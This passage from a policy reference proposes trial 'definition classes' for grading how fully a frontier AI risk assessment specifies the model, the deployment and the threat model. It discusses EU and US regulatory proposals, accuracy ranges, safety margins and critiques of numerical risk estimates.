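| New uses, or new software around the model | The deployment |
| A serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one | Often the threat model, or what people know about the safeguards |
| Better testing methods, or signs that earlier tests did not reflect real use | The evidence |
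| A condition that the developer listed in advance | Whatever the developer listed |

If a developer deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment and report before releasing the change. In other cases, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish them. A developer must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip an update if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model's capabilities, tendencies, tools and other means of acting have not changed.

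That last exemption leaves a gap, because attackers can change their methods while the model stays the same. The general duty should still apply if a new method seriously weakens the case for release, but the developer has to notice it first. A regular review would be more likely to catch a slow change in criminals' behaviour.

The AI Office may also receive the details late. A developer acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days after release if it first sends an interim version. The interim version must give the reasons for releasing the model and any major changes to the wider risks, but it can omit the full description of the model and the detailed risk analysis. Until the full report arrives, the AI Office may have the developer's conclusion without most of the information needed to judge how well defined the assessment was.

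### US proposals on training, release and further development

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, contrasts the speed of AI with the slowness of political institutions. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing for leading developers. The law would also put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

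Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes two proposals in Congress. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Both would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

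| Decision | Proposal | What an assessor could study at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to train a model | Amodei's outline | Plans, earlier models and, once training starts, early test results |
| Whether to release it | MONITOR Act | The finished model, its safeguards and the planned access |
| Whether to use it to build its successor | Amodei's outline | The finished model and the developer's own staff and tools |
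| How fast capabilities may grow | SAFE AI Act draft | Results from a series of models |

Approval before release implies a fairly high level of definition, because officials can insist on testing the finished model. Officials deciding whether to block training have to act on forecasts, because training would be over before a well-defined assessment was possible. Such forecasts are often unreliable, so the power to block training would work better if officials could also stop training at checkpoints.

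The waiting period would come at a better time for an assessor, because by then the model exists and the developer knows which employees will use it and with which tools. Sixty days would give outside testers far more time than METR had with Mythos 5.1, but it would barely cover the laboratory work in a trial like Active Site's.

A limit on the growth of capabilities would need tests that are comparable across models more than a precise risk estimate for any one model. Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months. METR studied three successive versions of Anthropic's Mythos between June and September 2026, so the models officials assessed could be very different from those lawmakers had in mind.

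#### The regulatory capture objection

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", the shaping of regulation by an industry to serve its own interests, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Large companies can spread the cost of lawyers, evaluators and delays over far more revenue than a new competitor can. They also have much of the expertise needed to design the tests, so they might favour tests that their own models pass easily.

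This objection is serious, but it is stronger against some requirements than others. At SaferAI's cost per scenario, expert estimates for nine scenarios would cost about $90,000, which is very little for any company able to train a leading model. Approval that takes months could hurt a small company much more, but the waiting period would restrict whoever has just built a much stronger model, usually one of the leaders.

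A vague rule is also open to capture, because companies effectively write much of the standard themselves if each developer decides what counts as an appropriate scenario or margin. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by setting minimum requirements in public and applying them only to the most powerful models. Small developers would avoid most of the cost, and large ones would have less room to interpret the rules in their own favour.

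### What a class label would add

For a developer that follows the EU Code, a definition class would mostly repeat information in the Model Report. The report already covers the model's versions, expected uses, risk scenarios, assumptions and the conditions that would invalidate its conclusion. Assessors should determine the class from the report, because a separate form would waste time.

The class could still add a common standard. The Code requires developers to explain their assumptions about deployment, but it sets no limit on how many can be left open. Written criteria for each class would let an official say that a report falls short because, for example, it never specifies which attackers the safeguards should stop. Regulators could also ask for a more fully defined system before some decisions than before others.

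A grade would be useful to the public too. The Code requires developers to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can leave out commercial secrets and details that would weaken the safeguards. They could usually publish a grade without revealing either. But readers would have to trust the developer's grade unless an outside evaluator had checked it against the full report.

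Classes could also help with safety margins over time. Samwald and colleagues want a margin to reflect, among other things, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", but there is not yet an agreed way to decide which assessments are similar. If regulators recorded the class of each assessment and later compared its predictions with test results and incidents, they could see whether better-defined assessments were more accurate, though this would take a very long time for rare catastrophes.

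Canada has less need for a full set of classes because its final assessment describes a particular system with a known purpose. Printing the number of unanswered questions next to the impact level would be simpler. A department that saw "Level II, with 14 risk questions unanswered" would know that the level might rise before launch, and could still change the design.

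## A trial set of classes for AI: definitions, accuracy ranges and uses

The best evidence that better-defined assessments are more accurate comes from chemical plants, not from AI.

### Errors in different fields

| Case | What the assessor had specified | Error or spread | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs of 40 process plants | Anything from a research idea to nearly complete engineering | Average estimate 49% of final cost at the least defined stage, 93% at the most defined | Funding a plant |
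| Core melts, estimated in 1975 | Operating reactors | About 4 times too low by 2012, judging from only three accidents | Judging reactor safety |
| Loss of a Shuttle crew on an early flight | A finished vehicle with little or no flight experience | About 3 to 8,000 times too low, compared with a later estimate | Launching crews |
| When AI would match top virologists on a test | The test and the score | Typically at least five years too late | Preparing safeguards |
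| Novices' success in a laboratory with AI | The participants, tasks, tools and time | Median forecast about 5 times too high | Judging uplift |
| Epidemic risk with an assumed AI capability | The capability and the type of attacker | No outcome yet; stated range from 7 times below the estimate to 13 times above | Informing policy |
| Ransomware against small and medium-sized firms | The attacker, target and steps, and the AI's test scores | No outcome yet; stated range of about 14 times in either direction | Comparing defences |
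| Release of Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra | A finished or nearly finished model, its safeguards and broad threats | No numerical estimate of harm to check | Releasing a model |

Only the plant costs allow a fair test of how definition affects accuracy, because they include many similar estimates from different stages. Across fields, the subject seems to affect accuracy more than definition does, since the forecasts for a tightly specified laboratory trial missed by more than RAND's least defined cost estimates did on average. An AI scheme could therefore borrow AACE's method of setting classes but not its accuracy ranges.

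### Five trial classes

The classes below are this reference's own illustration. No developer, evaluator or regulator uses them.

The classes grade work that general risk standards already call for. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that an organisation should begin by establishing the scope and context, including the system's intended application, boundaries and operating conditions, the models and data it uses, and how others are likely to use it. They add that most AI-specific standards date from before general-purpose AI, when a system's purpose was easier to state.

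| Class | Model | Deployment | Threat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A purpose and a rough budget | A general intention, such as "a coding product" | A category of harm, such as cyber attacks |
| 4 | Chosen data, design and compute, or an existing model as a stand-in | A chosen form of access, such as a hosted service or a download | A type of attacker, target and attack |
| 3 | A trained version, with test results for the skills that the attack needs | Written rules for users, tools, permissions and safeguards | The steps of the attack, and what the attacker could do without the AI |
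| 2 | The exact version for release, tested with the tools and budgets that users could have | Safeguards and permissions tested as installed, and a stated scale of use | The main alternative routes too, including ways past the safeguards |
| 1 | The same version after a period of real use, with checks for changes | Records of who uses it, how much and with which tools | A comparison of the expected attacks with real incidents and attempts |

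The least defined of the three parts sets the class. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) has a similar rule. Evaluators rate each stage of a system's life cycle from 1 to 4, and the lowest rating becomes the overall one. If they don't get enough access to judge one stage, the whole system gets a 1. The least defined part may not add the most uncertainty, so weighting the parts would be better in principle, but nobody has the data to set the weights. Assessors should at least print all three grades, as in "Class 4 (model 3, deployment 4, threat model 3)".

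Assessors can treat minor gaps as exceptions, as in AACE's system. An assessment might be "Class 3 with exceptions" if the developer has not yet decided which human languages a coding agent will support. Not knowing whether the agent can reach the internet is too important a gap to be an exception, because internet access changes which attacks are possible. If assessors disagree about the class, they should use the less defined one. An assessment that covers "all future models in this series" should have no class unless the developer will keep updating the assessment. AACE treats cost estimates made decades ahead the same way.

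Unlike AACE's scheme, this one requires test results as well as the model itself in the model column from Class 3 onwards. Any engineer can understand a plant from its drawings, but an assessor can learn very little from a model's weights, even though they specify the model completely. The grade for definition therefore partly reflects evidence, so assessors should also report the quality of the tests separately. *AgentStripes* (2026), a maturity model for AI agents, combines capability and the strength of the evidence in one level but also publishes a separate profile of each.

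The Space Shuttle was fully designed but poorly understood when it first flew, so Class 1 requires a period of real use. A model that nobody has used can't do better than Class 2, however complete its documentation is.

### Accuracy ranges as factors

AACE gives accuracy as percentages above and below the estimate. This works for plants, which rarely cost more than a few times what the estimator expected. Estimates of harm can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Suppose an assessor puts the annual chance of some harm at 0.1%, and the true figure could be ten times lower or higher. As percentages of the estimate, the range of 0.01% to 1% becomes −90% to +900%, which looks lopsided even though both ends differ from the estimate by the same factor. Writing "within a factor of ten" is clearer, and also suits estimates made by multiplying several uncertain numbers, as most risk estimates are.

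A factor can't always be applied directly to a probability. An estimate of 30%, for example, can't be ten times too low, because no probability exceeds 100%. For likely events, the assessor can apply the factor to the odds instead. A 30% chance is odds of 3 to 7. Ten times those odds is 30 to 7, or about 81%, and one-tenth of them is 3 to 70, or about 4%.

Factors also fail when the starting figure is zero. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers who attack the control systems of a uranium processing plant. If nobody attempts this without AI, multiplying the current number of attempts by any factor still gives zero. The assessor has to estimate the number of attempts with AI directly.

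#### Why the upper side may need to be wider

Assessors usually leave things out, which tends to make a risk estimate too low. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to model catastrophic misuse and loss of control. The discussion suggested that many current methods may give only a lower bound on total risk, because they cover a fraction of the possible scenarios. The reactor and Shuttle estimates were also too low. But the forecasters in the laboratory trial overestimated how much AI would help, so the accuracy range shouldn't automatically be wider above the estimate than below it. A wider upper side makes most sense when the assessor has left out known routes to harm.

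There is another reason to look closely at the upper side, even when the range is symmetrical as a factor. Suppose the assessor's uncertainty is lognormal and the 90% range extends a factor f either side of the median. Then:

mean ÷ median = e^(σ²/2), where σ = ln(f) ÷ 1.645

The mean is only about 1.25 times the median for a factor of 3, but for a factor of 10 it is 2.7 times the median, which puts it above the middle half of the possible values. In the ransomware estimates from SaferAI's human experts, the average total damage also lay above the middle half of the distribution.

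Someone who is unsure which of several probabilities is right should act on their mean. If the median is 0.1% and the range is a factor of 10 either way, the mean is about 0.27%. Defining the system more fully could narrow the range to a factor of 3, which would reduce the mean to 0.125% even if the median stayed the same. Assessors should therefore say whether their headline figure is a median or a mean.

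#### The one range with some support

SaferAI's ransomware scenario is the only AI case here that has both a detailed threat model and a stated spread for total harm. It would be Class 4 in the trial scheme. The attack steps are defined well enough for Class 3, but the scenario uses test scores from two different models to represent the AI, and its only deployment detail is that attackers have unrestricted access.

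With late-2025 AI, the simulated experts' 90% range ran from about one-fourteenth of its logarithmic midpoint to 14 times that midpoint. To also cover the human experts' much higher estimates, the range might have to extend to 100 times the midpoint or more. These figures measure how uncertain the experts were, not how far their estimates were from the truth. They also apply to a single scenario, so another Class 4 assessment might have a much wider or narrower range.

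### Uses for each class

Jackson and colleagues point out that the same risk model can be good enough for one purpose and inadequate for another. Two models might give very different figures for annual damage but agree that safeguard A prevents more damage than safeguard B. That is enough to choose between the safeguards, but it doesn't show whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Jackson and colleagues suggest using conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates to decide that.

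| Class | Accuracy range for harm | Decisions it might support |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Not established | Planning tests, security and further research |
| 4 | At least 14 times in either direction for one ransomware scenario; otherwise not established | Starting training, up to the first checkpoint |
| 3 | Not established | Internal use, or release to a limited group |
| 2 | Not established | General release |
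| 1 | Not established | Continuing or widening a general release |

The last column gives the suggested minimum for how fully a system should be defined before an organisation makes each decision. Meeting that minimum is not permission to go ahead, because a Class 2 assessment may show that a release would be very dangerous.

General release requires only a Class 2 assessment because Class 1 requires records of real use, and no model could be released if those were needed first. A limited release can provide some of these records, but they are only partly relevant to the general public because a business that has signed a contract is less likely to misuse a model than an anonymous customer.

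Internal use needs a Class 3 assessment because the developer's own staff may give the model powerful tools and access to valuable systems. Tests before internal use should run on an isolated network, and the developer should check that the isolation works.

### The coding agent at four moments

The ransomware question about a new coding agent shows how a class could change. The details here are invented.

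| Moment | Model | Deployment | Threat model | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | 4: data, design and compute chosen | 5: "a coding product" | 4: criminal gangs using ransomware on small firms | 5 |
| Trained | 3: tested on practice networks | 4: a hosted service, with no final list of tools | 3: attack steps listed and compared with attacks without the agent | 4 |
| Released to 200 business customers | 2: final version tested with customers' tools and budgets | 2: vetted users, no internet access, safeguards tested | 2: also covers stolen accounts and ways past the safeguards | 2 |
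| Given internet access and the power to run commands | 3: same version, not yet tested with the new tools | 4: permissions still in draft | 4: new types of attack named, but no steps | 4 |

Deployment is the least defined part at the planning stage. The developer could reach Class 4 just by deciding to offer the agent as a hosted service rather than a download. That decision takes little effort, and an assessor would learn a lot from it about who could misuse the agent. Training then improves the model's grade to 3, but the class is only 4 because nobody has decided which tools the agent will have.

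By the time of the limited release, the developer has made those choices and tested the result. The assessor no longer has to guess whether a gang could use the agent to scan the internet for vulnerable firms, because the agent has no internet access. A thief with a customer's password could still use the agent to write malicious code, so the threat model includes stolen accounts.

The new tools take the agent from Class 2 to Class 4, although its weights are the same, because what the developer knows is mostly about an agent that couldn't reach other people's computers. The drop in class doesn't show whether the risk has risen a little or a lot, and the old estimate can't show this either.

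The Class 2 assessment still applies to customers who don't have the new tools. The developer could therefore keep the existing service running, test the tools on an isolated network, and offer them to a limited group once the new version reaches Class 3.

### Safety margins, expiry dates and comparisons

If an accuracy range exists, a regulator can use its upper end to set a safety margin. Suppose the regulator will accept at most a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of some harm, and the true risk could be ten times the central estimate. The estimate then has to be 1 in 10,000 or lower. If defining the system more fully reduced that factor to five, an estimate of 1 in 5,000 would be enough, so the developer would have a reason to specify more of the system.

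Without an established range, the regulator has to choose the margin by judgement and should say so. If the assessor has already tripled the estimate to allow for unknown faults, the upper side should cover only the remaining uncertainty.

A class also needs an expiry date. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that changes to a model, its software or its users' behaviour can make an audit misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that each certificate name the model version, safety settings and form of deployment it depends on, and that its rating fall automatically if any of them changes materially. They acknowledge that there is no agreed threshold for a material change. Giving the coding agent internet access would clearly be material and changing its colour scheme would not, but an update that made it 3% better at programming would be harder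 to judge.

Workshop participants generally preferred updating after important changes rather than on a fixed schedule, though they didn't agree on how often to update. The changes they named included a much more capable model, a new kind of attack and the failure of an important assumption. A fixed date is still useful as a backstop, because criminals can change their methods unnoticed. For example, a class could lapse after a relevant change or after six months, whichever came first.

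Classes could also prevent some bad comparisons between developers. Suppose one developer reports a 0.1% annual risk from a Class 4 assessment, and another reports 0.3% from a Class 2 assessment. If the Class 4 range were a factor of 14 either way, the first developer's true figure could be anywhere from 0.007% to 1.4%, so the comparison would show very little about which system is safer. Even two assessments of the same class would be comparable only if they covered the same harm over the same period.

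Readers also need to know who checked the class. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit provides. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks on one system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could detect deliberate deception by a well-resourced company, but the methods for this did not exist when the paper came out in January 2026. The assurance level is separate from the class, so a developer could have a Class 2 assessment that no outsider had examined or a Class 4 assessment that auditors had checked thoroughly. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an audit at the lowest level would cost $300,000 to $600,000. A leading developer could afford this at each major release, but probably not after every change of tools.

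### Calibration without catastrophes

Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can show that a model of catastrophic risk is valid without outcomes to compare it with, but the model is meant to help prevent those outcomes.

Assessors can test some parts of a risk model. For instance, a controlled trial can measure how much an AI helps novice hackers, and researchers can compare the result with the figure in the model. They can also vary each uncertain input to see whether it changes the model's risk estimate. If Class 3 assessments predicted the results of such trials better than Class 4 assessments did, that would be some evidence that defining the system more fully improves accuracy. The trials would not test later steps, such as how many people try to start an epidemic and how far it spreads.

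Pooling assessments would help to test estimates of moderately rare harms. Suppose 50 independent assessments each give a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of a serious incident. If they are right, there is a 78% chance of no incident in five years. If the true risk is ten times higher, that chance falls to 8%, so five years without an incident would be fairly good evidence that the risk had not been underestimated that badly. It would hardly help to detect an overestimate, because five years without an incident is likely even if the estimates are right. Pooling works less well if the assessments share attackers or assumptions, and it is useless for a risk of one in a million.

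### Existential risk and government policy

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make a stronger objection to numbers. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a theory or personal judgement, and that none of these works for human extinction caused by AI. There are no similar past cases. Scientists can estimate how often huge asteroids hit Earth from thousands of small impacts and well-understood physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

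A good track record is weak evidence that a forecaster can estimate very rare risks accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%, and so greatly exaggerates very rare risks. If the two predicted different sets of events, it would take about a hundred million forecasts with a standard scoring method to be 95% sure that the first would score better. If they predicted the same events, it would still take about 100,000 forecasts, by a rough calculation.

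Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect exaggeration. People who worry about AI are more likely to study it or make forecasts about it, and some scoring methods give an unlimited penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens.

The trial classes reflect much of this objection. An assessment of extinction risk would usually be Class 5, because its threat model is little more than a category of harm. Its accuracy range would be "not established", so a regulator could not use the estimate to show that a model was above or below a numerical limit. For ransomware, by contrast, there are many past cases.

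Assigning a class to a guess could still make it look scientific. A regulator could reduce that danger by describing Class 5 risks in words, without publishing a probability. But it would still have to decide what to do, and even doing nothing depends on some view of how likely the harm is. Narayanan and Kapoor are most concerned about burdensome policies, such as restrictions on openly released models. Their argument is convincing for those policies, because the people affected deserve a better reason than a number nobody can explain. It is weaker for precautions that impose little burden. They don't object to these forecasts in academic research, and accept that companies may find them helpful.

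### False confidence and new technology

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer call for more numbers, including guesses. The essay appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies catastrophic risks from AI, but the views are the three writers' own. They reviewed five developers' safety frameworks, dated between December 2023 and February or March 2025, and found that developers often wrote as if a test result were the model's true ability. Where a company said that a standard "is appropriate", for example, they suggested that it say "we believe". None of the frameworks included a process for estimating the probability of both known and unknown risks.

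Collman and colleagues expect honest numbers to show that current development is reckless. Their demand for numbers doesn't depend on that expectation, which not everyone shares. If a developer thinks the risk is small, publishing its estimate lets critics see why.

Definition classes could make false confidence worse. A Class 2 assessment with a tested model and a detailed attack may look complete, even though it leaves out other threats. Assessors could address this by listing poorly understood threats beside the others, each with its own class. In the version of its commitments that Collman and colleagues reviewed, Anthropic left out highly persuasive AI because it didn't yet understand the risk well enough. With a grading scheme, it could have published a Class 5 assessment of persuasion instead. This would still miss threats that nobody has thought of. An assessor could add an allowance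 for those, as Benjamin and colleagues did for new spacecraft, but no AI case supports a particular figure.

New technology creates a similar problem, as Christensen and Dysert acknowledge for cost estimates. A Class 2 assessment of a model far more capable than any before it may be less reliable than a Class 4 assessment of a small update.

A definition class can't correct for this, so assessors should report novelty separately. They could state how far the model's scores exceed those of any widely used model, and whether people have used its tools before. Regulators could then ask for more definition when the technology is new. For example, they could ask for Class 2 for the limited release of a record-breaking model, but only Class 3 for a minor update.

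### Narrow threat models and changing attackers

A developer could get a better class by assessing an easier question. Wisakanto and colleagues see this danger in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their writers may choose a convenient setting that is narrower than the real one, and so exclude some of the risks. In the trial scheme, a developer could earn Class 2 for an assessment that covers only ransomware attacks by one kind of gang through one kind of software flaw, then present it as an assessment of cyber risk in general.

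It would be better for regulators to choose a list of threats and require a minimum class for each than to grade every threat that matters to the decision and let the least defined one set the class. With a general-purpose model, some threat will always be vague, so under that second rule every general release would be Class 5 and the scheme would be useless. The EU's Code already names four kinds of risk that developers must assess, though each covers many different attacks. Developers would still have some freedom in how they divided up a threat, so they should also have to list the routes they left out.

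Requiring more detail also has drawbacks. Workshop participants doubted that the available data could support very detailed risk models, and Jackson and colleagues warn that extra detail can create a false sense of accuracy. More factors also mean more possible relationships to account for. Five uncertain factors form 10 pairs that might be related, and ten form 45, but most current models assume the factors are unrelated. For these reasons, assessors using Class 3 list the steps of an attack but don't have to put a number on each. If the data for the steps are poor, they can estimate the total directly.

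An assessment in a better class may also go out of date sooner. If a gang switches from phishing to buying stolen passwords, a detailed assessment about phishing no longer applies, while a vague one of "ransomware against small firms" still does.

Jackson and colleagues discuss models in which attackers and defenders react to each other, but these need many more uncertain inputs. The alternative is to keep the models simple and update them often, but participants worried that the field lacked the resources to keep up. Each assessment should at least state the period it covers. It is reasonable to assume that criminals will mostly use today's methods for the next three months, but not for the next five years.

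### Good definition and high risk

A model that criminals use every day could be in Class 1 if the damage is very well recorded, though some readers will probably take "Class 1" to mean "safe". The levels in *AgentStripes* can be misread in the same way, because they don't show whether a deployment is acceptable until somebody decides what level that deployment needs. Brundage and colleagues likewise note that auditors could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor.

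The numbering may add to the confusion. In PRA for AI, a higher risk level means more danger, so someone who knows that framework might assume that Class 1 is the least dangerous. Cost engineers know AACE's numbers, but few people in AI do. On a summary page, words such as "well defined, high risk" would be safer than numbers. The risk should always appear beside the class, in larger type.

### Listing assumptions without a grade

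An assessor could avoid many of these problems by publishing the assumptions without a class. Jackson and colleagues recommend recording the assumptions behind each input, with the evidence and the level of confidence. The people who maintain the risk model can then see which assumptions are affected by new information. For example, if attackers start to get past a safeguard easily, the maintainers can find every estimate that relied on that safeguard.

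Such a list is better than a class for an expert with time to read it. It shows what is missing and why, and it has no threshold that a developer could narrowly pass.

A list of assumptions is harder to use in a rule than a class. A regulator can require Class 2 before general release, but if it required "a satisfactory list of assumptions", almost everything about the requirement would be open to dispute. Long lists are also difficult to compare, and a missing item is easy to overlook unless the reader already knows what to expect. A fixed checklist would make missing items easy to spot without needing a grade.

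It is probably best for now to publish the list with separate grades for the model, the deployment and the threat model. Assessors would work out an overall class only when a rule required it. This keeps most of the detail and still lets busy readers see quickly that, for instance, nobody has decided who will use the product.

Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by giving officials the same invented assessments, some with only a list, some with only a class and some with both, then asking which products need more work before release. They could also ask several assessors to grade the same documents independently. If the assessors often disagreed by two classes, the criteria would need rewriting before anyone used them in a rule.
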